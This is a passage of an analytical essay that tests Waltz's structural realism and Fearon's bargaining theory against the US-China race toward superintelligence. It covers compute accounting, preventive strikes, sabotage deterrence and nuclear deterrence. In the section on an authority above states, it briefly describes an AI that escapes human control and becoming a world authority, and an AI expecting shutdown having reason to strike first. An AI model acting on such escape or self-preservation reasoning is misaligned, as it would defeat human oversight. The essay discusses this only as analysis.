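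Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, is more doubtful in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He thinks outside signals alone probably won't show whether anyone is using computing power for an authorized purpose. He suggests making countries and companies account for their computers until the amount of unexplained "dark compute" is small enough to tolerate. This would give rivals more information but be more intrusive. Better algorithms could undermine both approaches by letting people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, as Rendall and colleagues expect in the long run.

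States can cooperate in some ways without inspectors. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think countries could share methods for keeping AI under control for the same reason, since no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence.

### From racing to war

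Rendall and colleagues describe several ways an AI race could lead to war. It would speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A nuclear power that was falling behind might let software decide whether to launch, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this.

Governments might also misjudge their strength. They can count planes and missiles, but AI is hard to count and tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two states could therefore each expect to win, a danger that the political scientist James Fearon included in his 1995 theory of war. Sarah Kreps argues in the 2025 collection that this uncertainty before AGI arrives is the main danger, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Her argument depends heavily on openness, but Rendall and colleagues expect racing to make states more secretive. A fast, secret race would have the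 dangers of speed without the clarity she hopes for.

Fear of a shift in power is the most direct route to war. If AI began to improve itself rapidly, a government that was behind might decide to attack while it still could. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. They also recall that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, though neither attack took place.

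Katzke and Futerman argue that racing has drawbacks for the United States whether or not it can keep its research secret. If China can steal the research, it can keep up and the United States gains little by racing, but if China can't, it has more reason to attack the data centres. They also cite a war game about the race to advanced AI in which the states that fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

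Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that governments would attack a rival's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not destroy a programme, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over apparently harmless computing. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is a further danger because China and the United States might fight over it anyway.

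Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection edited at RAND, adds that fear alone doesn't start a war, because leaders must also decide that force is a good way to deal with it. China's leaders might prefer to let the Americans build AGI first and then copy it, in which case they would use spies rather than attack the data centres.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will prevent a reckless race. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that made a bid for dominance would expect its rivals to disable the project. To keep this stable, they recommend clear warnings about how a conflict would escalate, data centres far from cities, and more openness about what happens inside them. The proposal suits states with no authority above them because each would police the others. Such policing is also risky, since a government whose data centre is destroyed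 has to guess whether the attack is over.

### Whether AI would undo nuclear deterrence

Much of this fear assumes that AI could free its owner from the threat of nuclear retaliation. Fearon's 2025 chapter argues that it probably couldn't. The owner would need either to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in one strike or to build a nearly perfect defence.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time. Thousands of things would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, and the other side could add decoys. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a country from smuggling nuclear weapons in, as traffickers do with drugs. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's or China's, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon concludes that reaching AGI first would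 not increase a country's military power enough to justify panic.

Fearon also argues that if superintelligence could do anything the laws of physics allow, as some people reply, racing to get it would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers. Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion from the opposite assumption about what AI can do. If Fearon is right, the prize is smaller, which makes restraint easier in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

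Fearon allows that AI might still weaken existing nuclear forces enough to cause a costly new arms race, or make leaders quicker to strike in a crisis. He has no considered view on AI that acts for itself. Rendall and colleagues object that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against certainty, but no reason to think a disarming strike would work. Mueller's point may matter more in practice: leaders act on what they believe, so a false belief that deterrence is about to fail could still start a war.

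### An authority above states

Waltz thought that a world state would end anarchy but was unattainable in practice. AI might make one possible. Rendall and colleagues, citing Tinnirello's *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, write that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could take the world "from anarchy to hierarchy". Other states could not then resist its commands, so they would have little chance of racing or going to war against its wishes.

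Waltz's objections to a world state apply to this one too. States about to lose their independence would have a strong reason to attack first, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could support an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Superintelligence might also reduce the resources needed to maintain the force that Waltz thought a world state would need, which would make such a state easier to achieve and harder to escape.

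States could instead create a limited authority by agreement, such as an international agency that regulated superintelligence or had a monopoly on building it. Rendall and colleagues compare such proposals to the 1946 American plans for international control of atomic energy, and expect the proposals to meet some of the same obstacles. Governments would need to trust one another enough to set up the agency before it could give them reasons for that trust.

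Rendall and colleagues write that a superintelligence that escaped human control "might itself become the hierarch", or world authority. Until it was strong enough for that, people and the AI would, like states, have no authority above them. People might fear that the AI would soon overpower them, and the AI might expect them to shut it down. Each side could then have a reason to strike first, even if both preferred to cooperate.

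## Objections from later theorists, tried on the AI race

Waltz's critics have focused on the third image, and the case for an inevitable AI race between states depends most on that image. Most of these critics wrote long before anyone worried about such a race, so applying their arguments to it requires inference.

### Where the missing preventer belongs

In a 1996 book and again in *Understanding Man, the State, and War* (2009), the international relations theorist Hidemi Suganami attacked the claim that wars occur because nothing prevents them. The later work finds conceptual and logical errors in the steps that led Waltz to the third image. As Pechlivanis reports the argument, the absence of something can cause war only if its presence would make war impossible. Suganami calls the missing thing an "anti-war device" and says no such device could exist. Even if one could, Waltz had no reason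 to look for its absence only in the system of states. Nothing in human nature prevents war either, and Suganami thinks impartiality requires counting that absence too.

The same reasoning applies to AI. No world authority stops the United States and China from racing, and nothing in their leaders' characters stops them either. If people could not bear to run a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, they would not race even under anarchy. A first-image writer could therefore say that AI races occur because nothing in people prevents them, and that explanation would be as good as Waltz's.

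Pechlivanis adds that a world government would not rule out war, since civil wars break out under governments. Similarly, American AI companies race one another under a government that could stop them. A world authority might be just as reluctant to act, or might miss a secret project. Pechlivanis compares blaming anarchy for war to blaming a sick man's death on his not taking medicine rather than on his illness.

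Doctors do say something like that, though, when a medicine exists and usually works, even if it doesn't save every patient. Waltz's police don't prevent every bank robbery, and an authority that could inspect any large data centre and punish cheats would surely make an AI race less likely. But this defence of Waltz makes anarchy one of several conditions that would each reduce the danger if they changed, and the argument for concentrating on it becomes practical. Governments have at least set up inspectorates for nuclear material, while nobody knows how to change human nature. Waltz can't easily use that argument, because he thought a world state was unattainable.

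### Why the race began when it did

There was no world authority in 2006, yet the United States and China were not racing to build superintelligence. Anarchy, the absence of such an authority, therefore cannot by itself explain why the race began. Waltz made the same objection to explaining war by human nature, which does not change between war and peace.

Waltz's later work contains an answer. In his 1979 book, he defined the structure of the international system by both anarchy and the distribution of power, which varies. In his 1988 article *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz says that structure changes with the number of great powers. When there are several, they depend on allies they cannot control. If Austria-Hungary marched in 1914, Germany had to follow, because the collapse of its ally would have left it alone in the middle of Europe. In 1956, when there were only two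 great powers, the United States could disown the British and French attack at Suez without endangering itself.

Waltz argued that when there are only two great powers, neither doubts where the danger comes from. Each responds promptly to the other, treats the other's gain as its own loss and sees offensive intentions in defensive measures. Their characteristic mistake is overreaction, which Waltz preferred to the miscalculations of a world with many powers because he thought it would at worst waste money on arms and perhaps lead to limited wars.

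Waltz's theory, applied to two leading AI powers, predicts much of Washington's behaviour, though less of Beijing's. It also predicts that the race will probably not lead to war between them. But Waltz's view that overreaction is the lesser evil holds only if unneeded weapons do no harm in storage. An unneeded superintelligence might escape control, so building one could itself cause a disaster. Waltz also thought that the United States and the Soviet Union had fewer occasions to quarrel because they did so little business with each other. The United States and China, however, quarrel over chips that American companies design, Taiwan makes and Chinese companies want to buy.

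The number of great powers also does not explain the timing very well. The most obvious reason for a race in the 2020s is that AI became much more capable. Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), treats even the invention of nuclear weapons as a change inside states, because it left anarchy in place. AI would be the same kind of change unless it ended anarchy or changed the number of great powers. Waltz still thought such changes could be important. In 1988 he wrote that nuclear weapons had brought the probability of major war between nuclear-armed states close to zero.

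Waltz also thought nuclear weapons had made much of the arms race pointless. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after any attack, extra warheads made neither safer. Yet both kept building them, a puzzle that Waltz said could be explained only by looking inside the two countries. This is a problem for explaining the AI race by anarchy. If AI cannot disarm a nuclear power, as Fearon argued in 2025, then racing for military safety is as unnecessary as the extra warheads were, and Waltz would have looked for its causes in domestic politics. His argument had one exception, for a weapon that made a disarming first strike possible. The third-image account of a military AI race therefore depends heavily on whether leaders believe AI could be that weapon.

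### A world of cops

Waltz held that a state of war would exist even if every state wanted only its own safety. Randall Schweller objected in 1996 that such states would form "a world of all cops and no robbers" (quoted in Pechlivanis), in which nobody would have anything to fear. He argued that anarchy can produce a security dilemma only if some states might be predatory.

If the American and Chinese governments wanted only safety, and each knew this about the other, neither would need to fear conquest by the other's AI. But they might still race. An American official who trusted China's intentions completely could still doubt its engineers, and so want the United States, which he considers more careful, to build superintelligence first. His Chinese counterpart might feel the same way about American engineers. Schweller's objection concerns fear of malice, but states that want only safety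 can also fear each other's AI accidents.

Neither government can be sure that the other means no harm. Waltz wrote in 2000 that without an outside authority, a state cannot know that today's friend won't be tomorrow's enemy. Jervis argued in his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that states content with what they have struggle to reach even the goals they share, because a cooperative policy that benefits them if others cooperate may be disastrous if others do not.

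As Schweller words it, his argument requires only that predators be possible, so he is closer to Waltz than the joke about cops suggests. They still differ over what to study. If fear depends on how predatory a rival looks, the rival's plans and rhetoric are worth studying, and an American plan that opens with a race for "global dominance" will frighten people in Beijing more than anarchy alone would.

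### Whether calling it a race makes it one

Alexander Wendt argued in a 1992 article that "anarchy is what states make of it". He saw self-reliance and competition for power as habits that states have built up in dealing with one another, not as requirements of anarchy, so he thought rival states could learn to cooperate. For example, no world authority protects the United States from France, yet Washington does not treat French AI laboratories as a threat. But French laboratories are also well behind American ones, so the example doesn't show whether the reason is France's friendship or its weakness in AI.

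*AI and the Logic of Arms Racing*, a University of Chicago thesis published in June 2026, applies this kind of argument to AI. It calls the description of AI competition as an arms race "a performative act", meaning that the description helps produce the competition. The label shapes budgets, military planning and industrial policy, and these give the other country something real to respond to. The lobbying by American companies fits this account, since their warnings about China helped bring money and political support to their side of the race.

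The thesis also distinguishes three kinds of arms race. A latent race is over the things that make power possible, such as chips, computing power and talent. A conventional race is over weapons ready for use, and an existential race is one that governments describe as necessary for the survival of the nation or regime. The thesis finds all three in AI but considers the competition mainly latent, the kind it associates most closely with paths to war. It argues that existential races can encourage cooperation. If that is right, talk of national survival may be less dangerous than the competition over chips, which would continue even if people stopped calling it a race.

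It is also hard to tell how much the label causes the race and how much officials use it because a race is already under way. So far the label has had more effect in the United States, which uses it most loudly, than in China. Years of American talk about a race have not led Beijing to publish a plan for reaching superintelligence first.

Realists answer Wendt that a government cannot safely act on goodwill it merely hopes for. If Washington stopped talking about a race and slowed down while China built superintelligence in secret, the friendlier language would not protect the United States. But realists who give this answer concede that expectations matter. In a stag hunt, hostile talk can push a state's trust in its rival below the level needed for restraint, and a record of kept agreements can raise it. Wendt's argument is therefore most useful where a shared danger already makes restraint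 attractive.

### How rivalry changes the rivals

The American political scientist Peter Gourevitch raised a different objection in his 1978 article "The Second Image Reversed". He argued that scholars who traced foreign policy to domestic institutions often overlooked how much international pressure had shaped those institutions. A cause that appears to lie inside a state may partly be an effect of the international system.

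Government control over AI companies is a good example. In June 2026, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models by using export controls, which exist because the United States worries about what foreigners will do with its technology. The order looked like a domestic matter, but rivalry abroad had given Washington a way to control a company at home. Similarly, the Chinese government pushed some laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips, probably in part because the United States had shown that it could cut off the supply of American ones.

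This makes it harder to say which image explains the race between American companies. Washington could restrain them all and has mostly chosen not to, which is a second-image cause. One of its reasons is fear that China would get ahead, and that fear comes partly from anarchy. Adding up the shares of the two causes would count some of the same pressure twice.

Waltz can accept much of this. In 1988 he wrote that causes inside states interact with causes in the structure of the system, and that explanations limited to causes inside states mislead. In 2000 he observed that liberal democracies look less liberal as they prepare for a war they fear. He recalled German historians who, around the end of the nineteenth century, doubted that peaceful states could develop under daily threat from outside. This raises a difficulty for Amodei's coalition of democracies, because its safety depends on its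 members staying liberal through a long contest with authoritarian rivals.

However, outside pressure doesn't determine what happens inside a state. Fear of China was used to argue both for controlling American companies more tightly and for leaving them alone. The choice between these responses depended on domestic politics, so the second image still explains part of the outcome.

### Why rivals don't strike a bargain

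Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) raises the hardest problem for the third image. War destroys lives and wealth, so whatever its outcome, both sides would have done better to agree on that outcome beforehand without fighting. Anarchy explains why nobody stops them from fighting, but it does not by itself explain why they fail to reach such an agreement.

In his lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) explains the reasoning with a disputed border. Suppose the territory is worth 100, state A has a 60 percent chance of winning all of it, and war would cost each side 10. A can expect 50 from war (60 minus 10) and B can expect 30 (40 minus 10). Both would rather accept any border that gives A between 50 and 70 than fight. Political scientists call this interval the bargaining range, and in this simple model it exists whenever war costs more than peace.

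An AI race raises the same puzzle. Two countries that race hard and finish level have spent heavily and accepted a serious risk, only to end up where they started relative to each other. Fearon accepts that anarchy and the security dilemma may well produce arms races, but he objects that theorists usually argue from there to war without explaining what prevents a settlement. Although Waltz wrote about war, his third image is therefore a stronger explanation of racing than of war.

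Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational governments might fail to reach a bargain. He also considers a third, that the stakes cannot be divided, but thinks it is weaker. Powell (2006) argues that this third reason is really a form of the second.

The first reason is private information, combined with an incentive to lie about it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders knew better than Russia's how good the Japanese army had become. Russia refused to compromise because it thought Japan would not dare to attack. Japan could not simply announce its strength, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win might have ruined the plan. Military AI creates the same difficulty, because a government that has found a way into its rival's networks can hardly prove it without helping the rival fix the weakness.

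Private information also affects the stag hunt. Fearon thinks it farfetched that two states would have trouble with a stag hunt if coordination were their only problem, since they could talk. But in the example with a shared danger of 2, a state that intends to race gets 3 if the other restrains itself and 0 if both race. It gains by promising restraint whatever it plans to do, so the other side learns very little from the promise. In talks, Washington and Beijing would each need some way to check what the other says.

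The second reason is that governments cannot bind themselves to keep a promise once circumstances change. Suppose a declining state has a 60 percent chance of winning a war now but only 20 percent from next year. The prize is worth 1 a year, and a war does damage worth 1. If each year's delay reduces a benefit's value by a tenth, holding the prize forever is worth 10, and fighting now is worth 5 to the declining state. If it waits, its rival can give up at most the whole prize this year, which is worth 1. After that, the rival will offer only enough to prevent a war, which adds 0.9. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9, so the state attacks.

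Both states would be better off if the rising one could commit to generous terms in later years. It can't, because it will have no reason to keep offering them once it is strong. On Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept, even if it expects no attack. In 1914 Russia might have liked to promise Austria-Hungary and Germany that it would not press its advantage in the Balkans as its army grew, but the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

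AI probably worsens both problems, especially the second. A country close to superintelligence might sincerely promise to share the benefits and never coerce anyone, but once it had the technology, there might be nobody strong enough to hold it to its word. Spies, inspectors and published models can reduce secrecy, but they don't make such a promise enforceable. In Fearon's example, the problem arises even though the two states already agree about who is stronger and who soon will be. Proof that an American laboratory was months away from superintelligence could give Beijing a better reason to attack than rumours would.

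Anarchy matters again here, because a declining state could accept a promise about the future and stay at peace if a court or a world government could enforce it. Fearon compares states in the worst version of this problem to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The usual advice is to cooperate for as long as the other does, but that doesn't help someone whom the first betrayal would kill. People who expect superintelligence to bring permanent dominance see the AI race in much the same way.

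Fearon doubts that pure cases are common. Even in July 1914, leaders did not reason that someone was bound to attack because striking first was so valuable. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often narrows the range of deals both sides would accept. In the border example, suppose A's chance of winning is 65 percent if it attacks first and 55 percent if B does. The range of safe settlements then shrinks from 50–70 to 55–65. If those chances were 71 and 49 percent, A would demand at least 61 and B would concede at most 59, so no peace would hold without an enforcer. AI could therefore make war more likely even if it helped the attacker only somewhat and did not make a perfect first strike possible.

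Chips pose a related problem, because they are both something to bargain over and a source of future power. Fearon's example is Finland, which refused in 1939 to give Stalin some small islands, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more. The United States has a similar reason not to trade advanced chips for Chinese promises. But Fearon's work suggests that this kind of bargain fails only when the smallest possible concession shifts the balance of power sharply. Chips are easier to hand over gradually than an island, because a country can sell them in batches and stop if the other side cheats.

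A rising state can also avoid attack by giving up some of its new strength. European powers once did this by letting rivals take territory to match their own gains. A country that was ahead in AI could limit its computing power or share some of its technology, which would reassure a rival more than a promise of restraint later. If inspections exposed cheating early enough for the other side to catch up, neither government would need to trust the other's long-term promises. But if AI could improve itself from near parity to dominance in a few weeks, there might be no time to respond.

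Fearon admits that anarchy and private information are constant too, so neither can explain why bargains fail in one year and succeed in another. The costs of war and the size of the coming shift in power do vary. AI has given governments reason to expect a much larger shift than they expected in 2006, which explains their fear of one another better than anarchy alone.
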